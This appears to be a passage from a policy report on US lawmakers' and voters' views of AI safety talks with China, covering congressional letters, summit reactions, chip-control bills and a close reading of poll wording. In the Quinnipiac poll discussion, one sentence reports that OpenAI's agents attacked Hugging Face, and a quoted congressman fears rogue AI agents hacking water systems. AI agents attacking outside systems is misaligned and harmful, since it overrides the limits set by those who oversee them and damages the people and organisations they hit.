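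Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke on 15 September at a Washington conference calling for AI guardrails, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, saw the event as evidence that AI was disrupting the usual political alliances. But the two men's policy proposals differ widely, as Javaid and Huo (2026) point out in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*. In 2019, Bannon helped found the Committee on the Present Danger: China, a group that treats the Chinese Communist Party as a threat to America's existence. His alarm about AI makes him an ally for domestic rules, but he would have to change his mind about Beijing to support a treaty with China.

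### Democrats who ask for talks

In April, Sanders was almost the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation. By late September, 29 House Democrats and 17 Democratic senators had signed letters asking the Trump administration to discuss AI safety with China.

Gregory Meeks of New York and Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California led the House letter, which went to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 18 September. Lieu also signed it. The excerpt published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) closely matches the shared-threat framing. The signatories acknowledge many disagreements with China but write that "our nations are also vulnerable to the same AI risks." They want a dialogue on dangers that "neither country can manage alone."

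They asked for four things:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing channel for AI emergencies and for reporting unusual events
- action to keep advanced AI abilities from spreading to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on safety.

Five days later, the senators went further in a letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways to check compliance and to keep people in control of autonomous weapons. They also argued that Congress should not wait for Beijing before strengthening American safeguards, which addresses the worry that a deal could become an excuse for doing nothing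 at home.

In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators wrote that protecting "American safety and leadership in AI" would require working with many countries, beginning with China. They don't explain in the letter how the United States would stay ahead during a mutual pause.

A letter from Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, which House Democrats were circulating in mid-September, urged Trump to lead "a coordinated international effort" to set global rules for AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. Trump told the United Nations the following week that he rejected global control of AI, so a request for a direct understanding with Beijing had a better chance than one for global rules.

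Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia made the argument most plainly in November, when he said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their water authorities" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Listeners can accept this without liking or trusting the party, as long as they believe it wants its own water supply to work.

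### Democrats who stress competition

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer used Xi's visit to accuse Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and that Trump's export controls were the strictest in modern history.

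Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts appeared with Schumer at that news conference on 23 September, the same day Van Hollen's office sent the letter she had signed asking for an AI safety agreement with China. Meeks has also supported both competition and dialogue with China. In January he said there seemed to be an "overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race," and he has a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In September he led the House letter calling for dialogue.

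Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois is another Democrat who is hard to place in one camp. In June 2025, he and Moolenaar, on whose committee he was the senior Democrat, proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies. At a hearing around the same time, he said that nobody should release the most advanced AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

Warren, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi can believe without contradiction that China should have fewer American chips and that both countries should prevent accidents. But combining the two would make Trump's job harder, because Xi wanted looser chip controls and Democrats were asking Trump to win a more demanding safety agreement without loosening them. Whether Beijing would sign one anyway depends on how much it fears AI.

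### Reactions to the summits

Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for such a lavish visit. He called Xi a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator" and proposed topics for the state dinner, such as Taiwan and the Chinese navy's harassment of Filipino fishermen. In the same speech, he said he hoped for progress on trade and AI, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026).

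Other Republicans had complaints that did not involve AI:

- Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and three other Republican senators pressed the administration to go ahead with arms sales to Taiwan.
- Republican senators were angry about reports that China had helped Iranian soldiers aim at American troops, The New Voice of Ukraine wrote in *GOP senators rip Trump's red-carpet welcome for Xi over China-Iran ties* (2026), citing The Hill.
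- Some disliked how the red carpet looked, according to Talcott and Mueller (2026), in *Xi's visit met with Republican criticism*.
- Thom Tillis of North Carolina called the meeting a "WTF moment" and told CBS, "I just don't know what has changed" (Scribner, 2026, *Tillis rips Trump's Xi meeting as a "WTF moment"*).

Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, defended the summit. He valued constructive contact between the two presidents because their countries are the largest military powers and the leading competitors in AI, IANS reported in *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He also said America must stay ahead, and that it had better models than China but was slower to put them to use. Like Meeks, Daines wants both competition and contact with China, but he mainly wanted a stable relationship, while Meeks asked for specific safety measures.

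Democrats attacked the summit over trade and human rights. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store," and Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, criticized Republican senators for blocking his resolution against China's intimidation of critics abroad. *Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi* (Reed, 2026) reports that members of both parties asked what the visit had achieved. Few of these critics thought discussing AI accidents with China was itself a mistake.

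Moolenaar's support for the November trip fits this pattern. When he backed the trip, he also asked Congress to write Trump's export controls into law so that a later president could not easily drop them.

### Would Republicans have accepted the same talks from Biden?

The pact on scientific cooperation that the United States and China have had since 1979 offers a rough comparison. Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018 with little controversy. When it came up for renewal in 2023, ten House Republicans urged Biden's State Department to let it expire because they feared that China's military would benefit from joint research. They were led by Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the committee Moolenaar now leads. Biden signed a narrower version in December 2024 that excluded AI.

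That may not be the double standard it appears to be, because both parties had become more hostile to China between 2018 and 2023. A Chinese balloon had crossed the United States in February 2023, and Republicans might have objected to a renewal by Trump that year as well.

The September summit shows that Republicans will criticize Trump over China, sometimes harshly. They may have refrained from criticizing the AI dialogue because he was leading it, or because its aims were so modest. An incident channel does not slow any American company or send China any chips. Their response to a Trump proposal for verified limits on AI, or to a Democratic president's proposal for the same incident channel, would be a better test of which explanation is right.

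### Bills and letters

Congress's most successful bills on China and AI would restrict chips. The requests for cooperation have come in letters, which bind nobody.

| Measure | Backers | What it asks for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling bill, January 2025 | Hawley (R) | No AI trade, investment or joint research with China | Not passed |
| Chip-tracking bills | Cotton (R) in the Senate; both parties in each chamber | Location checks on advanced chips | House committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026; Senate version added to a package for the defense bill |
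| Chip-equipment bill | Ricketts and Risch (R), Schumer and Kim (D) | Pressure on allies to stop selling chip-making machines to China | Added to the same Senate package |
| Ansari letter, September 2026 | House Democrats | American leadership on global AI rules | Trump rejected global control of AI |
| Meeks–Bera–Jacobs letter, 18 September 2026 | 29 House Democrats | Dialogue, red lines and a crisis channel | Governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel that month |
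| Van Hollen letter, 23 September 2026 | 17 Democratic senators | Formal agreement; consider a mutual pause | No agreement on limits or a pause |

Bessent proposed incident alerts to Chinese officials two days after the House Democrats wrote to him. He had probably prepared the proposal already, so it is more likely that Democrats and the Treasury wanted the same thing than that the letter persuaded him. The letter also meant that Trump's channel had potential Democratic supporters, if either side wanted to present it that way.

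The Senate package had not reached a vote by late September because the defense bill was delayed until after the elections. Industry groups were trying to have the chip-tracking bill removed, arguing that trackers would make foreign buyers distrust American products. One of these groups was the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. The Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on behalf of ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's opposition.

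### Attacks on cooperation, and the answers

**One criticism is that anyone who trusts Beijing is naive.** In December, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an interview to two House committees, Moolenaar said Huang had been "very naive about the challenge we face from China" and had professed not to know about the danger of Chinese espionage (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Huang wants to sell chips to China, which is different from discussing AI accidents, but critics can make the same charge against diplomats and scientists.

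Van Hollen and his colleagues respond by pointing to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but still signed arms agreements with ways of checking compliance. A deal therefore does not require trust. But AI is harder to check than missiles, and the senators asked for detailed technical work on verification.

**One objection is that China will steal what it learns.** The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American AI systems, ABC News reported. Someone who believes this will be wary of American experts explaining to Chinese colleagues how they test their models. Supporters can keep sensitive technology out of the talks and leave the chip controls in place. Sensitive technology is easier to protect with an incident channel than with shared testing. The House Democrats asked for contact between researchers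 but didn't specify what the researchers could share.

Some critics think **talks make a dictatorship respectable**. Before Xi's visit, Moolenaar's committee released a video calling him "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world." The state dinner especially bothered Wicker. But in his speech he also wanted Trump to raise Taiwan with Xi and hoped for progress on AI, which suggests an answer to this objection. Governments can hold safety talks without banquets and use meetings to make demands. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Budd, both Republicans, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Other lawmakers wanted Trump to secure the release of Americans held in China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026).

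The remaining charge is that **safety rules serve the companies that ask for them**. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. He was talking about US regulation, but the same suspicion applies to an international agreement that Anthropic helps design. Trump's own post dismissing AI doom as a hoax contains a reason to doubt the theory, because he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

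Democrats have also criticized a company. Warren said Nvidia's Jensen Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during Xi's visit, because Nvidia profits when Washington relaxes its chip controls. Complaints from both parties support having someone other than the companies judge the risks. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," and their bill would have a federal program do the evaluations.

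### Contact with China as a political weapon

In April, Bessent and Fox News criticized Sanders's Chinese guests. This is still the clearest case of opponents using contact with China against an AI safety advocate. The criticism does not seem to have done lasting damage to the cause. Sanders kept campaigning, dozens of Democrats asked for talks with China within five months, and Bessent opened some himself.

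In November 2024 Cruz raised a similar suspicion about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. He asked the attorney general to look into the centre and suggested that it might have needed to register as a foreign agent because of its work on American AI policy. Britain is a close ally, so an American group that met regularly with Chinese officials would be an easier target.

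In November, Moolenaar attacked Huang over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman whose company had obtained more than $12 billion of advanced chips, some of which investigators suspect reached China illegally. Moolenaar said that the Chinese Communist Party can pressure "every Chinese national" to follow its orders. Critics of the unofficial dialogues could use the same argument against contact with Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and every other Chinese scientist who attends them.

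An American advocate could respond by publishing the guest list, telling the US government about the meeting beforehand and keeping technical secrets out of it. The former officials in the military AI dialogues already brief the Pentagon before and after they travel. Republicans who attack such meetings now have to explain why a professor should not discuss AI accidents with Chinese experts when Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, does so with a Chinese vice premier. They can answer that Bessent represents the government, but that objection concerns who should talk and concedes that the subject is worth discussing.

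## What do Republican and Democratic voters say?

Most Americans would rather cooperate with China than try to limit its power, and most want companies to develop AI carefully. But pollsters have rarely asked about China and AI in the same question, so it is harder to tell how many people would support an agreement with Beijing about AI. Democrats give fairly similar answers however pollsters ask about cooperation, while Republican support for it has ranged from a third to more than three quarters.

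### Cooperating with China in general

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, has tracked how Americans feel about China for almost 50 years. In its survey of 10–21 July 2026, respondents had to choose between two approaches to China. 57% chose friendly cooperation and engagement, and 40% chose actively limiting the growth of China's power (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

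Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives preferred cooperation. Republicans split according to whether they supported Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Of the 61% who called themselves supporters, 63% wanted to limit China's power. Among the other Republicans, 57% preferred cooperation.

These figures imply that about 44% of all Republicans chose cooperation. In July 2025 only a third did, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, compared with 66% of Democrats and 66% of independents. Democratic support has barely changed since then, so Republicans have moved further. Republicans also warmed to China later. The Chicago Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) found that mainly Democrats and independents had warmed to China. By 2026 Republicans had too, giving it an average of 31 on a scale from 0 (very negative)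 to 100 (very positive), up from 20 in 2024.

Kafura notes that the general shift toward cooperation matches the direction Trump has taken since he met Xi in Beijing in May, but that his base has not embraced it. Some of Trump's most loyal voters may have followed him on China, but two months after the summit, most MAGA Republicans still wanted to hold China back. Unlike other Republicans, they also consider the tariffs on Chinese goods a success, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*.

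Few people who favor cooperation do so because they like China. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of adults on 23–29 March, 34% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, including people who only lean toward each party, had a favorable view of China. About two thirds of Democrats choose cooperation, so many of them must want to work with a country they dislike. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026), by the center-left think tank Third Way, found that more voters see China as a competitor than as anything else, and that fewer call it an enemy than in 2023.

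The Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council commissioned the most recent survey, which ran from 25 September to 5 October 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington. Brookings published the results in December as *How do Americans see China?* (2026). People in both parties considered avoiding a military conflict with China a very important goal, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. They also agreed that China wants to replace the United States as the world's dominant power.

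Democratic and Republican voters differed on their other goals. Most Democrats said that cooperation on shared challenges, such as climate change and arms control, was very important. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with the idea of China equaling or surpassing American power. Using climate change as an example may have widened the gap, because many Republicans reject cooperation on it for reasons unrelated to China.

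Republicans' answers show a concern with which country would be ahead after an AI agreement. Telling these voters that an agreement would make both countries safer doesn't address that concern. But Republicans already regard avoiding war as very important, so Scott Bessent's argument that the AI dialogue prevents misunderstandings seems better suited to them than a warning about runaway AI, though the survey tested neither message.

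### A survey that found no party gap

One survey seems to contradict all this. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports that 59% of Americans want Washington to "work more closely with China's government" on diplomacy and other matters that concern both countries. The share is 65% among Democrats, 63% among Republicans and 39% among independents. Collitt, Jao and Tsai wrote the report for Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans that promotes constructive relations between the two countries. Committee of 100's *Groundbreaking Research Shows Americans Favor Cooperation with China, Despite Washington's Tough Approach* (2026) calls the result a "bipartisan consensus."

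The figure for independents looks wrong, since independents usually fall between the parties, and in the Chicago Council's survey a few weeks later they matched the Democrats. But the overall results of the chart's survey suggest that the chart didn't swap Republicans and independents. If the weighted sample was 43% Democrats, 36% Republicans and 21% independents, the three party figures average 59%, as published. The same proportions also reproduce the 23% overall support for banning Chinese students and researchers from coming to the United States to do research, which 16% of Democrats, 34% of Republicans and 18% of independents supported. With the Republican and independent figures on cooperation switched, the average would be only about 55%.

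The numbers are therefore consistent, but the Republican figure is uncertain. Committee of 100's *State of Chinese Americans 2025 Survey Methodology* (2025) explains that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,021 people between 19 May and 29 June 2025. NORC deliberately interviewed many more members of minorities than a random sample would contain, including 717 Chinese Americans, and only 324 white people. It then weighted the answers to match the population by race, age, sex, education and region, but not by party. Most Republicans are white, so the Republican result depends heavily on the white Republicans in the sample, who probably numbered fewer than 200.

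A small sample can't account for the 30-point gap with the Chicago Council's survey, which found only a third of Republicans in favor of cooperation that summer. The wording of the question probably explains more of it. Committee of 100's question does not mention limiting China's power, and it describes cooperation on matters that also affect Americans. A Republican could agree to that and still want to hold China back. The question also refers to "the United States government," which Trump led in June 2025.

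This is encouraging for advocates of the shared-threat framing, since the question's phrase "policies that affect both countries" is close to their message. But the survey gave no example of such a policy, and someone thinking of fentanyl or trade might feel differently about AI.

### Cooperating on AI

On 15–18 May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. The question did not name China. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 51% chose coordination and 49% chose acting independently, a gap within the three-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, six in ten Republicans favored acting independently, and independents split evenly.

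The same voters agreed much more about AI policy at home. When Fox asked whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. The gap was 6 points, compared with about 20 on working with other countries. Republicans were therefore skeptical of international cooperation on AI safety, not of AI safety in general.

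It is hard to know what voters took "other countries" to mean. One might have thought of Britain and Japan, another of China and a third of the United Nations. A Republican who doesn't want to coordinate with allies would presumably be even less willing to coordinate with China. But one who dislikes international organizations might, like Trump, accept a deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

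#### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 about lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Support did not differ significantly between Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

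This result is surprising because many Republicans in Washington would object to an international agency with any enforcement power. One reason for it may be that a machine that decides whom to kill is easy to picture and dislike, and banning it would not slow down ChatGPT or put anyone out of work.

Before people answered, the researchers gave them a briefing and arguments for and against the treaty, which experts on each side had reviewed. One argument against it was that enemies might use such weapons anyway and gain an advantage, and one argument for it was that the risk of the weapons getting out of control was too high. Between 60% and 64% of people found the opposing arguments convincing, and between 74% and 81% found the supporting ones convincing. At least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing, and most people still ended up supporting the treaty.

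Supporters had already heard the main objection, so the result is more robust than one from a question asked without a briefing. It is also less typical, since voters in an election hear arguments from candidates and advertisements rather than a balanced briefing. The argument also mentioned enemies without naming them. Hearing that China would sign the treaty and might cheat could have reduced Republican support. Even without China being named, support had fallen from 81% in March 2024.

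#### Polls that name both China and AI

The poll closest to the subject comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group surveyed only Republican voters, at a time when the White House was considering an executive order on oversight of AI models. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that 77% supported "President Trump directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China."

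In Fox's poll, only about 40% of Republicans wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI. Republican support was nearly twice as high when China was named, even though naming China should have made cooperation less popular with them.

The most obvious explanation is that Republicans who trust Trump may have been approving of him rather than of the negotiations. A Democrat reading the same question might have said no. "Negotiating a set of rules" also sounds tougher than "coordinating," since a listener can imagine Trump making China accept rules it would rather avoid. The question did not specify what the United States would accept in return, so someone could support negotiating while opposing any limit on American companies, which is roughly the Trump administration's position. Only an experiment that varied the name and the verb separately could show how much each contributed.

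The same poll found that 83% of Republican voters were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. This figure combines terrorism, a danger the United States shares with China, with a danger that China itself might pose, so advocates can't tell from it which of the two worries Republicans more.

Americans in both parties also want to keep certain technology away from China. American Compass, a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people in May 2026 and found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips, even though respondents were sharply divided about the economy in general. For example, 58% of Democrats wanted to encourage Chinese investment in the United States, while nearly 60% of all Americans wanted to prevent it. Advocates such as Dario Amodei, who would combine talks with chip controls, are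 therefore not asking voters for anything unusual.

Contact between scientists seems less controversial than contact between governments. Only about a third of Republicans and a sixth of Democrats in the Committee of 100 survey wanted to ban Chinese students and researchers from coming to do research, according to Collitt and colleagues. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to end joint AI research with Chinese institutions may be stricter than most Republican voters want, although the survey question was about research in general and people may feel more protective of AI.

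#### After the September summit

Quinnipiac University and the AP-NORC Center both began interviewing for national polls on 24 September 2026, the day Xi visited the White House. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults until 27 September, and AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 until 28 September. Neither poll's published results include a question about the new AI dialogue or the incident channel. No other national poll published by early December seems to have included a question about them, or about the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November.

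The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Misuse therefore looks like a more promising theme than loss of control with the general public. But it is riskier for advocates of cooperation with China, because listeners may think of the Chinese military unless the speaker mentions terrorists.

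Keeping AI under human control has support in both parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said the government should make it a priority, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered it extremely or very important. The parties differed more on how much priority to give competition with other countries. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also used the phrase "human control" in their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, so an American politician could defend that kind of agreement in terms that voters in both parties already accept. But the poll asked people about their own government's policy. They were probably thinking of American companies, and their answers don't show that they would trust a Chinese promise.

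### Slowing down when China might lead

Few Americans oppose AI rules in principle. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that in May 2026 only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. AP-NORC found in September that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view. Opponents of regulation argue that slower progress would let China win, so it matters whether voters still want caution after hearing that argument.

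Both Republicans and Democrats care about the United States leading in AI, but Republicans care more. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

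Age made a bigger difference than party. Being the leader was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 or over, but to 26% of those under 30. Yet in Fox's May poll, voters aged 65 or over favored coordinating with other countries by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were evenly split. Many older voters apparently want the United States both to lead and to coordinate, which is close to the message that Amodei and Bessent use.

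Many Americans also doubt that the United States leads in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, 30% put China ahead and 17% the United States. Bessent justified talking to Beijing by saying that the United States was in the lead, a premise most voters do not share. People who think China is ahead might see a slowdown as surrender, or might conclude that there is less to lose by slowing down. Pollsters who ask about "giving up the lead" can't tell these reactions apart.

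#### Four polls that ask people to choose

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer rapid development, but most Republicans also preferred careful development.

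Change Research, a polling firm that works largely for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 whether they would accept stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. A majority would, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less enthusiastic, but more of them wanted the stricter rules than opposed them.

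In March 2025 the firm asked 2,299 registered voters a milder version of the question, about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in both parties supported stricter rules. Most of the same voters also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, but that most choose safety when they can have only one.

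*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 Politico poll, which found that 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, they were split on whether it was acceptable "to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping ahead of other countries.

If people made choices the way the simple race model from earlier assumes, a real chance of human extinction would outweigh almost any advantage over China. Some who hesitated may think the chance is real but tiny. Others may think an American slowdown would not make anyone safer, because China would build the same systems anyway. Those people have a reason to want an agreement that slows both countries, but the question, as Goddard quotes it, did not offer that option.

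The Fox and Change Research polls, like the one above, asked what the United States should do alone. The shared-threat argument is that neither country should have to slow down alone. Support for a mutual slowdown could be considerably higher than for a unilateral one, or lower if voters expected China to cheat. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to consider a mutual pause, but there is no good measure of how many voters agree with them.

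The fourth poll is older, from late June 2024. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates what it calls "a more cautious path" in AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute also asked about two ways to use the American advantage in AI. Half of voters wanted to use it to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing.

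The institute also found that 63% of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Voters were already cautious about AI and suspicious of China well before Trump returned to office.

### Why the polls give different answers

Support for caution falls when a poll question describes greater downsides to it. The table compares the gains and risks described to respondents in five polls.

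| Poll | What caution would bring | What it might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Companies meet independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% for caution |
| Balara on the Fox News poll, December 2025 | Better management of risks to the United States | Unstated, though the fast option would keep the US ahead of countries like China | About 80% for caution |
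| TIME on the AI Policy Institute poll, June 2024 | No release of tools that terrorists and adversaries could use | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% for caution in both parties |
| Swartz on the Change Research poll, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | The lead in AI, which would go to China | A majority for caution |
| Goddard on the Politico poll, September 2026 | A lower risk of AI destroying humanity | Falling behind | Split |

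The pollsters surveyed different people over more than two years, so the wording can't explain every difference, but the order of the results makes sense. Hardly anyone opposes safety standards when the only downside is some delay to a technology that most people think is moving too fast. The AI Policy Institute went further and presented caution as a way to protect the country from its adversaries. A voter who wanted to beat China could pick the careful option for that reason, so voters hardly had to choose between safety and competition.

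An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, supports the same conclusion. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits was almost the same in both parties. It weakened when respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, but rapid development remained a minority position.

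#### Choosing and rating

When pollsters ask people to rate two goals separately instead of choosing between them, people can support both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop developing powerful systems, and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least 46% must therefore have given both answers. Claims Journal notes that these answers don't show how people would rank AI safety against competition with China.

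A forced choice produces a ranking, but it can make people seem more certain than they are. Fox's two answers on coordinating with other countries add up to 100%, so nobody is recorded as unsure. When Pew asked an easier question, which country is ahead in AI, and offered "not sure" as an answer, a third of people chose it, so some of Fox's respondents were probably close to guessing.

The wording of a rating question also matters. Pew found that 77% considered it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. A month earlier, American Compass asked about "winning the AI race" and found 54%. The two organizations used different samples, and perhaps different answer scales, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But some Americans may want the country to lead in AI without liking the idea of a race, in which case politicians who use the race framing may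 be losing the support of people who share their goal.

A hypothetical voter could give all these answers without changing her mind. She voted for Trump, belongs to the MAGA movement, distrusts Beijing and thinks AI companies are reckless. If the Chicago Council asks about China in general, she says she wants to limit its power. If Fox asks whether to develop AI carefully or quickly, she says carefully. If Fox asks about coordinating with other countries, she thinks of the United Nations and says the United States should act independently. She likes the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules with China because she expects him to win. If Politico asks whether it is acceptable to slow down and fall behind, she says no.

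Advocates and opponents of a deal with China could each accurately quote one of her answers in support of their position. Her view of a particular agreement would depend on its terms, especially on whether China would have to slow down too.

#### Who paid for the poll

Several of these sponsors wanted a particular result. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Institute campaign for AI safeguards, and Committee of 100 promotes better relations with China. A sponsor can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, either by choosing a question that makes its policy sound easy or by asking twenty questions and publicizing the five most favorable results.

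The AI Policy Institute, which has a stake in the issue, found 75% support for a careful approach. Fox News, which does not campaign for AI regulation and has many conservative viewers, found about 80% with a similar question, in a poll run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. The institute's bias therefore probably affected its result less than the mild wording that both questions used.

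Committee of 100 found near-equal support for cooperation in both parties, but the Chicago Council has repeatedly found a large gap between them. In another finding, 77% of Republicans said they would support Trump negotiating with China on AI, but no other pollster has asked a similar question yet. Until one does, ideally with a version that leaves out Trump's name, that number is best treated as a sign of what is possible with favorable wording.

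Sampling methods differ too. Fox draws names at random from a national list of voters, and Pew and AP-NORC use panels meant to represent all adults. The Maryland researchers used commercial panels of people who had signed up to take online surveys, and weighted the results, including by party, to correct for imbalances. People who volunteer for surveys may be more agreeable than average, which could raise support for any proposal. All national polls are also less precise about each party than about the country. In a sample of 1,000 people with perhaps 400 Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans is about five points. A gap of two or three points between the parties could therefore be sampling error, but Fox's gap of about 20 points on coordination is far too large for that.

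### Do voters care enough for it to matter?

In the spring of 2026, few voters would have punished a senator for supporting or opposing an AI agreement with China. The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

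Many of these voters may have been expressing general unease rather than predicting extinction, since people who had thought carefully about extinction and believed in it would presumably worry about little else. Their opinions about cooperating with China on AI are probably even less firm, because the subject is less familiar and involves views on both China and AI. A campaign can change such opinions more easily, in either direction. If a party leader strongly opposed an AI agreement, some of the support that pollsters now find among that party's voters could disappear quickly.

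AI has become more important to voters since then. By the end of September it was a key issue in the midterm elections, Claims Journal reported, and many candidates in both parties were running against its expansion. But these candidates were responding largely to electricity prices, data centers and fears about jobs, and a candidate can win votes on those issues without having any position on China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of people opposed having a data center in their community, up from 65% in March.

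Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it would handle AI well. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. Either party therefore has room to take up an agreement with China as its own cause, but a president who signed one could not count on the public's confidence.

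## Does the wording or the messenger change minds?

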